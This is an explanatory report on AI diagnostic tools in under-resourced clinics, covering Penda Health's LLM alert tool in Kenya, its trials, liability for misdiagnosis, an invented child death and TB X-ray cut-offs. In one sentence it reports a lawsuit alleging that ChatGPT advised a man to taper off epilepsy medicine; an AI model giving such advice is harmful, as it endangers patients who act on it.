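# AI diagnostic tools in under-resourced clinics: safety, human oversight and who answers for a fatal misdiagnosis

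## The clinics, the tools and the people who might answer

AI diagnostic tools suggest what is wrong with a patient, warn of possible mistakes in care, or score medical images for signs of disease. In a well-staffed hospital, a specialist can check the result. Clinics with few or no doctors have begun to use these tools too, and the person reading the screen there may be the most senior clinician in the building. If that person does not notice an error by the tool, it reaches the patient. If the patient dies, the health worker, a local government, a software company and a technology firm on another continent may all have had some part in the death, and the family may struggle to find out which of them must answer for it.

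### Care without a doctor

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures and reports that clinical officers fill the gap in Kenya. These are mid-level health workers with a three-year diploma who see patients without a doctor present. They complete a year of supervised practice after the diploma, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). They then treat patients of every age, for acute and chronic illness, often with no senior colleague to ask.

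The median consultation in the Kenyan clinics that Agweyu and colleagues studied lasted 11 minutes. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who appears in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), says her team sees five or six patients an hour. Korom and colleagues list limited diagnostics among the structural problems of Kenyan primary care, along with high patient volumes and patients who arrive late in their illness. A small child's fever may come from a cold, malaria, pneumonia or the start of sepsis, and these can look much alike on the first day. Without an X-ray or a blood test, the officer has to rely on the parent's account and a physical examination.

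The clinics in both studies are among the better equipped. They belong to Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi with on-site laboratories and pharmacies, an electronic medical record since 2017 and regular audits of its clinicians' work. A rural public clinic may have none of these, and in the smallest health posts a community health worker with less training than a clinical officer can be the one making the decision. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to rural or public clinics.

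Care without the tool also carries risks. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system, according to earlier research cited by Agweyu and colleagues. Some of these people will have died because a drug, oxygen or a hospital bed was unavailable, which diagnostic software cannot fix. But the number is large enough that withholding a useful tool also leads to deaths, and these are hard to see because nobody investigates the absence of a warning.

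Njeri recalls thinking that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, until an alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The AI model behind the alert cost about four US cents per patient to run. One remembered success is weak evidence of how the tool affects the average patient, and the formal evidence is mixed. A first study at Penda found fewer clinical errors with the tool, but the later randomised trial found no significant fall in treatment failures. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, an opinion article, says AI might bridge the gap in African primary care and asks whether its promoters are honest about how much remains to be done.

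### Two kinds of tool

Njeri's alert came from clinical decision support, which is software that gives a health worker advice about a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment. Older versions followed fixed decision trees and covered only a few common conditions. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that reads the clinician's notes and writes advice in ordinary language. The tool at Penda, AI Consult, works in this way:

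1. The officer types into the electronic record as usual. Each time she leaves an important field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the record system sends what she has written so far to the model.
2. Standing instructions go with the notes. They summarise clinical guidelines, describe the clinic's circumstances and give examples of mild and serious problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
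4. Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer may open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical one, and the officer must acknowledge it before she can go on, though she remains free to change nothing.

The model reviews only the officer's notes, so its review leaves out any sign that the officer did not look for or did not type.

The other main kind of tool scores images. NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, also lists image recognition separately from decision support in its guidance on AI. An image tool might take a chest X-ray and return a number for how likely tuberculosis is. Someone then has to choose a cut-off, the score above which the clinic sends a person for further testing. The difference between the two kinds of tool matters after a death, because with an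 image tool an investigator can ask what the score was, what the cut-off was and who set it. The output of an LLM depends on the notes, the instructions and the version of the model, and Penda's design allows the clinic to replace one model with another.

### The human check

NHS Resolution places AI systems on a spectrum from assistive, where they support a clinician's decision, to autonomous, where they act without direct human oversight. AI Consult is assistive. Human oversight means giving a person the job of noticing and correcting the tool's errors before they affect the patient. Clinicians exercise this oversight through overrides, which are decisions not to follow the tool's advice. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm, so "oversight has to stay active".

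Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, works against human oversight. An officer used to warnings may also take the absence of one as a sign that the patient is well, and then there is no advice on the screen to disagree with. An early version of AI Consult displayed nothing when the model had no concerns, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added a green check mark, which let them move on but also gave a busy officer a small signal of approval from a system that had read only her own notes.

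The strength of automation bias in such clinics needs to be measured. The review *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) found that clinicians adopted the tool's harmful and beneficial outputs at different rates, which is at least a reason not to assume that they sort good advice from bad. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, raises the possibility that clinicians with few chances to consult a colleague are more likely to accept a tool's output uncritically. The trainees did not describe automation bias as a major problem at present, and they work in a far richer system, but a clinical officer alone on a night shift has fewer colleagues to turn to than they do.

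### Liability and accountability

Liability is a legal duty, enforceable in court, to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it. Accountability is broader and covers the duty to explain what happened, correct it and accept the consequences, including before professional councils and regulators. It is possible to face one without the other. A council may strike an officer off its register even if she owes the family nothing, and a company may pay a settlement without explaining what happened.

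A family can bring a claim on several legal grounds. Negligence means causing harm by taking less care than the law requires in the circumstances. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs its staff commit at work. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller answer for harm from a defective product. Some countries also have no-fault compensation schemes, which pay an injured person or a bereaved family without proof that anyone was negligent.

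Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, writing from a teaching hospital in Ghana, distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. She describes an "accountability vacuum" when nobody has clearly allocated the duties of testing, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system, or when nobody carries them out. This can happen even in a country with good rules on negligence.

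### Who made AI Consult

The chain of parties behind a single tool can be long. AI Consult is a well-documented example.

Penda Health owns the clinics and employs the clinical officers. Its clinical quality and IT teams helped design the tool. EasyClinic, a software company, supplies the electronic record and connected it to the model. EasyClinic and Penda worked out when the model should run and how its answers should appear. OpenAI, a US company, developed the model, GPT-4o, and sells access to it under a commercial licence. It gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance during the tool's development, funded the first study and took part in the analysis. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis of the later trial, which PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored and the Gates Foundation paid for.

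The state is another party that might answer. Kenya's health ministry, its Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County all approved the first study. But the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices in Kenya, determined that the product fell outside its scope, Agweyu and colleagues report. AI Consult therefore had permission to be studied, but not a regulator's finding that it was fit for sale.

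It is unclear who counts as the maker of AI Consult. A newspaper report, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics* (Marita, 2025), credits EasyClinic with developing it. Korom and colleagues describe joint work by Penda and its record-system vendor, and the part that reads the notes and writes the advice is OpenAI's. This could matter a great deal to a family with a claim about a defective product, since such a claim needs a manufacturer or a seller, and at Penda the clinic's owner helped make the product.

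### An invented death

The following case is invented. It involves no real patient, clinic or company.

A mother brings her 14-month-old child, who has a fever and a cough, to a county-run clinic. A clinical officer sees the child and enters the visit in the electronic record, where an LLM tool reviews the notes. The tool flags no problem, and the officer sends the child home. The child dies of pneumonia the next night.

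Six parties might have to answer for this invented death. Each had some power to change the outcome beforehand.

| Party | Part in the invented case | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officer | Saw the child and sent the child home | The examination, the notes, a referral to hospital |
| County | Owns the clinic and employs the officer | Staffing, equipment, training, the choice of tool |
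| Vendor | Sold the tool to the county | The instructions to the model, the threshold for an alert, the screen |
| Foreign model developer | Made the underlying AI model | How the model behaves, the terms of its use |
| Health ministry | Oversees the health system | The rules on which tools clinics may use |
| Donor | Paid for the tool's introduction | The conditions attached to the money |

The known facts do not show why the tool gave no warning, or whether a competent officer would have recognised the pneumonia without it. A small change in those facts, such as a warning that the officer dismissed, would shift much of the blame. The officer is the easiest of the six to find because her name is in the record, and tools of this kind leave the final decision with the clinician. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a clinician may be liable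 both for following wrong advice and for rejecting correct advice.

### The record of real deaths

No court or inquiry appears to have ruled yet on a death tied to an AI diagnostic tool in an under-resourced clinic, but the evidence for this is thin. A handful of searches of news sites, the open web and PubMed, an index of medical research, found no such ruling up to early December 2026. None of them covered a database of court judgments, so there could well be a local decision that no journalist or researcher wrote about.

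Elsewhere, legal cases involving medical AI are beginning to appear. In England, NHS Resolution has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor in a patient's care, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, which cites an opinion article of September 2026. These claims do not establish that AI played a part. In the United States, the court in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* considered heart-disease prevention software and gave weight to a licence under which the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, treats the case as a sign that contract terms can help a supplier's defence. Chinese hospitals have adopted the DeepSeek model on a large scale, but *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, an article of November 2025, reported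 no known lawsuits over it, and the misdiagnosis cases it discusses came from fake news. *'डॉक्टर को भूल जाओ, मैं सही सलाह दूंगा'* (2026), a Hindi news report in Amar Ujala, describes a lawsuit over a death, in which the parents of a 31-year-old American engineer allege that ChatGPT advised him to taper off his epilepsy medicine. ChatGPT is a consumer chatbot, and there was no clinician between its advice and the patient.

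Six patients died during the randomised trial in the Kenyan clinics, and independent reviewers found no causal link to AI Consult in any of the deaths. The trial's investigators acknowledge that it was too small to detect rare harms. The earlier study is more informative because Korom and colleagues reviewed 12 safety reports, which Penda's staff file when they believe care has gone wrong. Two of those reports concerned deaths.

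One of the two patients who died was a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart. The clinician was in the comparison group, for which the tool ran in the background and stored its alerts without displaying them. These included several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access to the tool. It produced red alerts recommending oxygen and a recheck of the child's breathing. It is unknown whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not reliably visible in those first weeks and Penda was not yet tracking whether anyone acknowledged them. The study, which was conducted by the clinic network and the model's developer, classified both deaths in hindsight as potentially preventable if clinicians had seen the alerts and acted on them.

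The infant who died was similar in age and symptoms to the patient in the invented case, but the tool did produce a warning in the infant's case. In three other reports it gave no warning, as in the invented case. These included a child's misdiagnosed peptic ulcer and a drug unsafe in early pregnancy, where AI Consult did not suggest a safer course. None of the three patients died.

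## Testing a tool before clinics rely on it

In the invented case, the tool gave no warning about a child with pneumonia. Before buying it, the county could have asked how often that happens. There are three main ways to find out: giving the model written questions, comparing clinicians' work with and without the tool, and running a randomised trial that follows patients after they go home. Researchers in Rwanda and Kenya have now done all three, so a buyer can see how much each kind of test leaves unanswered.

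### Written questions

A desk test checks a model's answers to written cases, with no patient at risk. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from the questions of 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. The workers recorded descriptions of typical patients in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings, for example because they were inaudible or gave too little detail for a clinician to answer, which left 5,609 questions. Five LLMs answered nearly all of these, and so did a group of 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses. Senior Rwandan doctors then rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 criteria, using a scale of 1 to 5. The criteria included agreement with medical consensus, important omissions and the likelihood of harm.

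All five models outscored the clinicians. GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, averaged 4.53 in English. The best model, Google's Gemini-2, beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. Length may explain part of that gap, since the doctors scoring the answers appeared to favour the models' long, structured responses and marked the clinicians down for omissions. A busy health worker might have preferred a shorter answer.

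In Kinyarwanda, four of the models lost an average of 0.15 points but still scored higher than the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced unusable output. The drop could be larger in daily use, because a voice tool in a village has no linguist to correct its mistakes. In the study, linguists checked every transcript against the recording before the models received it. They also checked the English translations, and changed all but 586 of the 2,784 produced by the team's first translation program.

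A test like this can rule out a bad model cheaply, as each answer cost less than half a US cent to generate. A high score is harder to interpret, because the nurses had already thrown out the questions that lacked detail. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) similarly criticises medical benchmarks for measuring performance on patients whom researchers selected, when a clinic must see whoever walks in, including people who cannot describe what is wrong.

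The format of a desk test can also make a model look worse than it is. A paper in Nature Medicine reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test forced the model to pick one of four letters and barred it from asking questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. A fair desk test of a tool like AI Consult would copy the way officers use it, by giving it real, half-finished notes as they stand when the officer leaves a field in the record.

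### Error counts from live visits

Penda Health and OpenAI tested the tool in working clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to receive it. After some departures, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579.

OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to review the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They rated the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

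Those percentages are relative. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits. Together the two figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, so most errors remained. They found an error in 46.2% of visits where the tool's last signal for the diagnosis was red, and in 20.5% where it was green. Most of these errors were probably not dangerous, but a green signal did not reliably mean that the diagnosis was free of error.

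The physicians often disagreed. Two of them independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement on whether an error was present scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since they did not know who had the tool, random disagreement would tend to make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

A bigger problem is that the physicians were judging the notes, and the tool changes the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If an officer listens to a child's chest either way but writes it down only when an alert prompts her to, she will score better with the tool even though the child received the same care. Errors in history-taking, where writing more improves the score most directly, fell by 32%, more than any other kind.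 Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits, but concede that a model may give higher ratings to notes shaped by another model's feedback. Its ratings showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings.

Like the tool, the physicians can miss errors that don't show in the notes. In the invented case, a physician who read a tidy record of a mild cough might have rated the care as good, even if the officer had never counted the child's breaths.

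Penda also telephoned patients eight days after the visit, but about 60% did not answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who, in the physicians' judgement, had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for.

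The results also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, before Penda began coaching clinicians to act on the alerts, diagnostic errors fell by only 6.4%, a drop that could have been due to chance. A county that buys the software without the coaching therefore cannot count on the 16% reduction.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues then measured patient outcomes. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 people at 16 Penda clinics. They randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because an officer would remember the tool's advice when treating later patients. Fifty-two officers worked with the tool and 51 used the same record system without it.

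Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure, which covered three things:

- coming back with unresolved symptoms
- needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care
- suffering a safety event, such as a missed diagnosis, a life-threatening event or death

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which reports counted. Two of them judged each report independently, without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

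Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher. But there was no detectable difference in correct antibiotic use, wrong prescriptions for malaria or the diagnosis of malnourished children. Much as in the earlier study, records improved with no measurable change in how patients fared.

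The result could mean that better notes do little for patients, or that the trial was too small to detect a benefit. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore change few outcomes.

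### Why the raw rate and the odds ratio disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, yet the odds ratio suggests fewer failures. Both figures can be right.

The odds of failure are the number of patients who failed treatment divided by the number who did not. From the raw counts, the odds ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560), or about 1.08. The published ratio of 0.77 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences in failure rates between clinics and between officers that are unrelated to the tool. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but under 9% of those in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at a clinic like Zimmerman, perhaps because its patients are sicker, the tool group's raw failure rate rises for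 reasons unrelated to the tool.

Made-up numbers for two clinics show the effect:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 105 of 5,000 (2.1%) | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) |

In an example of Simpson's paradox, the tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people.

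The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues convert it to between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more for every 1,000 patients. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but some of that agreement comes from their method, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. A modest benefit is plausible, and a large increase in treatment failures is unlikely.

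### The arithmetic of rare harm

A fatal misdiagnosis is much rarer than a treatment failure. Besides the six deaths, the trial recorded 27 hospitalisations, and the reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. The investigators use the word "safe" in the paper's abstract, but in the discussion they warn against treating the result as evidence of equal safety.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, gives a simple way, called the rule of three, to estimate how high a risk could still be when no events have been seen. If the true risk to each patient is p, the chance of seeing no events in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk still reasonably compatible with zero events is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n.

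For the 4,693 patients in the tool group, 3 ÷ 4,693 is about 0.064%, or 1 in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so up to about 256 visits a year could end in serious harm from the tool without contradicting the trial. This is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. But a buyer who hears "no related deaths in the trial" should also know this limit.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug safety. The tool group included 1,097 children under five, so the ceiling for patients like the child in the invented case is higher still, at about 1 in 366.

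Even these figures assume that the trial would have caught every harm and traced it to the tool, and there are reasons for doubt:

- The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the comparison group. A single death among the 61 could matter.
- They excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral on arrival, so the trial offers little evidence about the most obviously ill patients.
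- A missing warning is hard to classify as harm. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues treated three cases in which the tool suggested no safer course as failures to prevent harm, not as harm the tool had caused. By that standard the invented death would not count against the tool either. The trial's separate audit of 1,000 red alerts cannot settle the matter, since it covered only visits where the tool did give a warning.

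Counting every death and hospitalisation, whatever the cause, avoids having to assign blame for each one. In the tool group, 14 patients died or were hospitalised, compared with 17 in the comparison group. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data fit anything from a large reduction to nearly double the odds.

Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that PATH commissioned during the trial. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and a co-author, told the US public radio network NPR that it would take about 139,000. The investigators decided not to extend the trial because of cost and logistics.

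Penda sees 100,000 patients in about three months, so a network of its size could include enough patients for a test during ordinary use. But once every clinic has the tool, no clinics without it remain for comparison. Introducing it to a few clinics at a time, in random order, would preserve a comparison group until the rollout ended.

### When the model changes

The trial tested GPT-4o. OpenAI plans to shut down the two dated versions of the model on its retirement list on 14 January 2027, after three months' notice, and recommends gpt-6-luna as a replacement. Clinics will then be unable to get the model family used in the trial through OpenAI's standard service.

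Newer models score much higher on HealthBench, a test that grades answers in realistic health conversations against criteria written by physicians. A chart from OpenAI shows GPT-4o scoring 32.0% and the later model o3 scoring 59.8%, and even o3 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. A current model will probably make fewer mistakes than the one in the trial. Keeping an old model because it was tested in a trial would be a poor way to protect patients, even if the developer allowed it.

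But most of the evidence for the newer models comes from tests done outside clinics. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes measuring progress with HealthBench and a related test. Both consist of written conversations, so they cannot show what happens when a tired clinical officer types three lines about a feverish child.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that an update can raise a model's overall accuracy while getting some cases wrong that the old version got right, and that no single signal reliably predicts which ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge the relevance of documents, found similar losses, and traced part of the difference to the wording of the instructions. Neither is a medical study, but the effect of wording should worry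 anyone who runs a tool like AI Consult, because so much of it consists of instructions.

Penda's staff spent months adjusting those instructions. For example, they made missing vital signs trigger a red alert, and relaxed the standard for a complete history after too many alerts appeared. A new model could apply the same wording more strictly or more loosely, and so give officers too many warnings or too few. Speed also matters, because even good advice is of little use once the officer has explained her plan and the patient has gone to the pharmacy. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly.

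Each time the model changes, the count of patients used to measure rare harm starts again at zero. Nobody can run a 100,000-patient trial for every update, so a more realistic check is to run the same stored cases through the old and new models and have a clinician read every case where the advice differs. In its general advice to customers, OpenAI similarly recommends running representative requests through both models before switching.

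### From Nairobi to a rural public clinic

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's regular audits left less room for improvement, and that a clinic with fewer resources might gain more from the same tool. That may be right, because an officer working without a colleague or recent training makes more errors that a tool could catch.

The same lack of resources can stop the tool from working. Penda had to revise its instructions so that the model would not ask for tests its clinics did not offer, and a rural clinic offers even fewer. Advice to refer a child is worth less when the hospital is hours away and there is no transport. The record system runs over the internet, so the tool stops working when the connection fails. Even in Nairobi, slow responses made the tool less useful in its first weeks, and some clinicians wrote their notes only after the patient had moved on, so any warning came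 too late. A public clinic that keeps paper records during the day and types them up in the evening would get almost no benefit from the tool.

Patients' illnesses also differ from place to place. About a fifth of the questions from Rwandan health workers (1,133 of 5,609) were about malaria. In the Nairobi trial, the analysis of malaria prescribing was based on 59 patients who received an antimalarial drug. The trial therefore provides very little evidence of how the tool handles malaria, which may be the illness that officers in a malarial district see most.

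Some researchers are building desk tests for under-resourced clinics. *IyàwóBench* (2026) consists of 200 synthetic fever cases, in a mix based on 1,200 real visits to 19 public health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. These cases are closer to those of the invented county's clinic than anything from a private network in a capital city, though they don't test a tool on real patients.

### What a buyer should demand

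A county health department cannot run its own version of the Kenyan trial. It can refuse to pay until the vendor has met some conditions, most of which cost little:

1. The vendor should identify exactly what it tested, including the model version, the instructions and the rules for each alert. The trial report calls its model the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which matches neither of the dated versions on OpenAI's retirement list, so even careful researchers can leave this unclear. Openness is possible. Penda's instructions are public, and outsiders can ask for a demonstration copy of the whole system for $700 plus up to $500 a month.
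2. The vendor should test the tool on records from the buyer's own clinics, in the languages staff use, with incomplete notes left incomplete. The buyer should ask how many dangerous illnesses the tool missed in each age group, because an average score will not show it. The invented county needed to know how many children with pneumonia got no warning. With X-ray software, the answer also depends on the cut-off.
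3. The tool should run silently in the buyer's clinics before anyone relies on it, as it did for the comparison group in the first Penda study. Doctors should then re-examine a sample of patients who triggered no alert, since notes alone may hide what the officer missed. If they find no missed serious illness in 300 such patients, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 1%. Somebody must also read the red alerts on the same day, because hidden alerts did nothing for the young adult with chest pain.
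4. Any claim about patient outcomes should come with the number of patients, the number lost to follow-up, the kinds of patient left out and the name of whoever paid for the study.
5. The contract should forbid changes to the model or its instructions without notice and a repeat of the local tests. If the model developer forces a change, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o, the vendor should have to finish those tests before the old model shuts down.
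6. The budget should include checking after the launch. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that reviewing one answer per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they paid their own reviewers. Few health ministries could afford that, but a county can afford to review a random sample of visits and every death.

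## Setting the cut-off for software that reads medical images

Unlike an LLM tool, whose threshold for giving a warning lies somewhere in pages of instructions, software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) has a single numerical cut-off that the health programme can choose. People who score below it usually go home without a laboratory test, so this choice largely determines, before any clinician has seen a patient, what share of sick people the programme will miss.

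### From an X-ray to a score

Specialists call this software computer-aided detection, or CAD. A radiographer takes a digital X-ray, often in a van or a tent. A neural network searches the image for abnormalities that suggest TB and returns a score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. Anyone who scores at or above the cut-off gives a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the DNA of the TB bacterium. Most of the studies below used a test called Xpert Ultra.

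The software's score is not the probability that a patient has the disease. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes the screening of 52,835 people in Uganda with a product called qXR, which gives scores from 0 to 1. Among people who then had a laboratory test, only 2.9% of those who scored between 0.5 and 0.59 had TB, and even among those who scored 0.9 or more, only 23.7% did.

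The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended this kind of software since 2021. Programmes may use it in place of human readers to screen people aged 15 and over for TB, but they don't have to, because the recommendation is conditional. WHO (2025) kept this recommendation in its guideline on TB and comorbidities. In June 2025, WHO approved six products after an independent evaluation. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a patient organisation's copy of the announcement, includes a reminder that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before they start treatment.

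Such screening already reaches many people. One South African programme had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by December 2024, according to the Stop TB Partnership, an international TB body. *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes*, an article republished by the vaccine alliance Gavi in November 2026, still uses that count. In Delhi, a programme screened 168,568 residents of urban slums between July 2025 and March 2026 and confirmed TB in 877 of them, as The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports.

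### What the cut-off does to 10,000 people

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Lowering the cut-off raises the first and reduces the second. If a programme screens 10,000 people and 1% of them have TB, two sums give the consequences:

- sick people missed = 100 × (1 − sensitivity)
- healthy people sent for a laboratory test = 9,900 × (1 − specificity)

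Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, give real values for South Africa. They pooled five community screening studies and compared the scores of 501 people who had TB with those of 938 who did not. The software, version 7 of CAD4TB, scores from 0 to 100. The second and third rows of the table come from the sums above, and the other figures come from the study.

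| Per 10,000 people screened, 100 of them with TB | Laboratory test for everyone | Cut-off 5 | Cut-off 24 | Cut-off 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity of the software | – | 90.4%, 44.9% | 76.2%, 70.6% | 62.1%, 89.7% |
| People with TB whom the software clears | – | 10 | 24 | 38 |
| Healthy people sent for a laboratory test | 9,900 | 5,455 | 2,911 | 1,020 |
| TB cases found in the end | 65 | 59 | 50 | 40 |
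| Healthy people wrongly diagnosed with TB | 198 | 109 | 58 | 20 |
| Total cost of tests and treatment | $305,338 | $220,036 | $145,636 | $89,086 |
| Cost per case found and treated | $4,698 | $3,745 | $2,940 | $2,207 |

The laboratory test also misses people with TB, so testing everyone finds only 65 of the 100. It would have missed some of the people with TB whom the software clears, so raising the cut-off from 5 to 50 clears 28 more people with TB but reduces the number of cases found by only 19.

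The higher setting misses those 19 people, and a programme can estimate that number before it takes the first X-ray. A clinician cannot easily correct the error afterwards, because the people missed have gone home with a negative result. Whoever chooses the cut-off is therefore making a safety decision, whatever a court might later decide about their legal responsibility.

The people missed at a low cut-off may be less likely to infect others. Scott and colleagues identified 44 people who were probably infectious, and the software flagged all of them at a cut-off of 5 and 41 of them at 17. But the group is small, and one sign of infectiousness was a cavity visible on the X-ray, which the software should be good at finding.

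### The pull of the budget

A cut-off of 50 has the lowest cost per case but finds the fewest cases. A programme that has to report its cost per case to a donor is under pressure to choose it.

The cost of each additional case found is a better guide than the average cost per case, because it makes a health ministry compare finding more cases with other uses of the money. From the totals in the table, lowering the cut-off from 50 to 24 costs about $5,700 for each additional person found. Lowering it from 24 to 5 costs about $8,300, and testing everyone without the software costs about $14,200. A ministry might reasonably decide that $8,300 would save more lives if spent on something else.

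Another argument for a higher cut-off is that fewer healthy people are treated for a disease they do not have. At a cut-off of 5, almost two people are wrongly diagnosed for every case found. However, Scott and colleagues left out the later consequences of a missed case, including the people whom that patient goes on to infect. Counting those consequences would favour a lower cut-off.

The savings also look smaller when costs include the whole screening operation. *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis* puts the cost in peri-urban Uganda at $1,299 per positive laboratory result with a cut-off of 0.1. A stricter cut-off reduced that figure only modestly, because it saved on laboratory tests but spread the cost of taking the X-rays over fewer positive results.

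### How a programme in Manila chose its number

WHO advises programmes to calibrate the cut-off locally and then keep monitoring it. The Stop TB Partnership lists four strategies, ranging from "set and forget" to a full calibration study. WHO's research programme on tropical diseases has published a toolkit for the full study, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) consider the full study the most rigorous option but say it may be impractical for some programmes. Their paper, *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describes a simpler method that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières used in Tondo, a crowded and very poor district of Manila.

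The team began with 641 X-rays taken in the months before the software arrived. Radiologists had sent 35% of the people in these X-rays for a laboratory test. The team ran the same images through CAD4TB, ranked the scores, and found that with a cut-off of about 27, the same share would be sent for testing. The team started with a lower cut-off of 25 to miss fewer people with tuberculosis.

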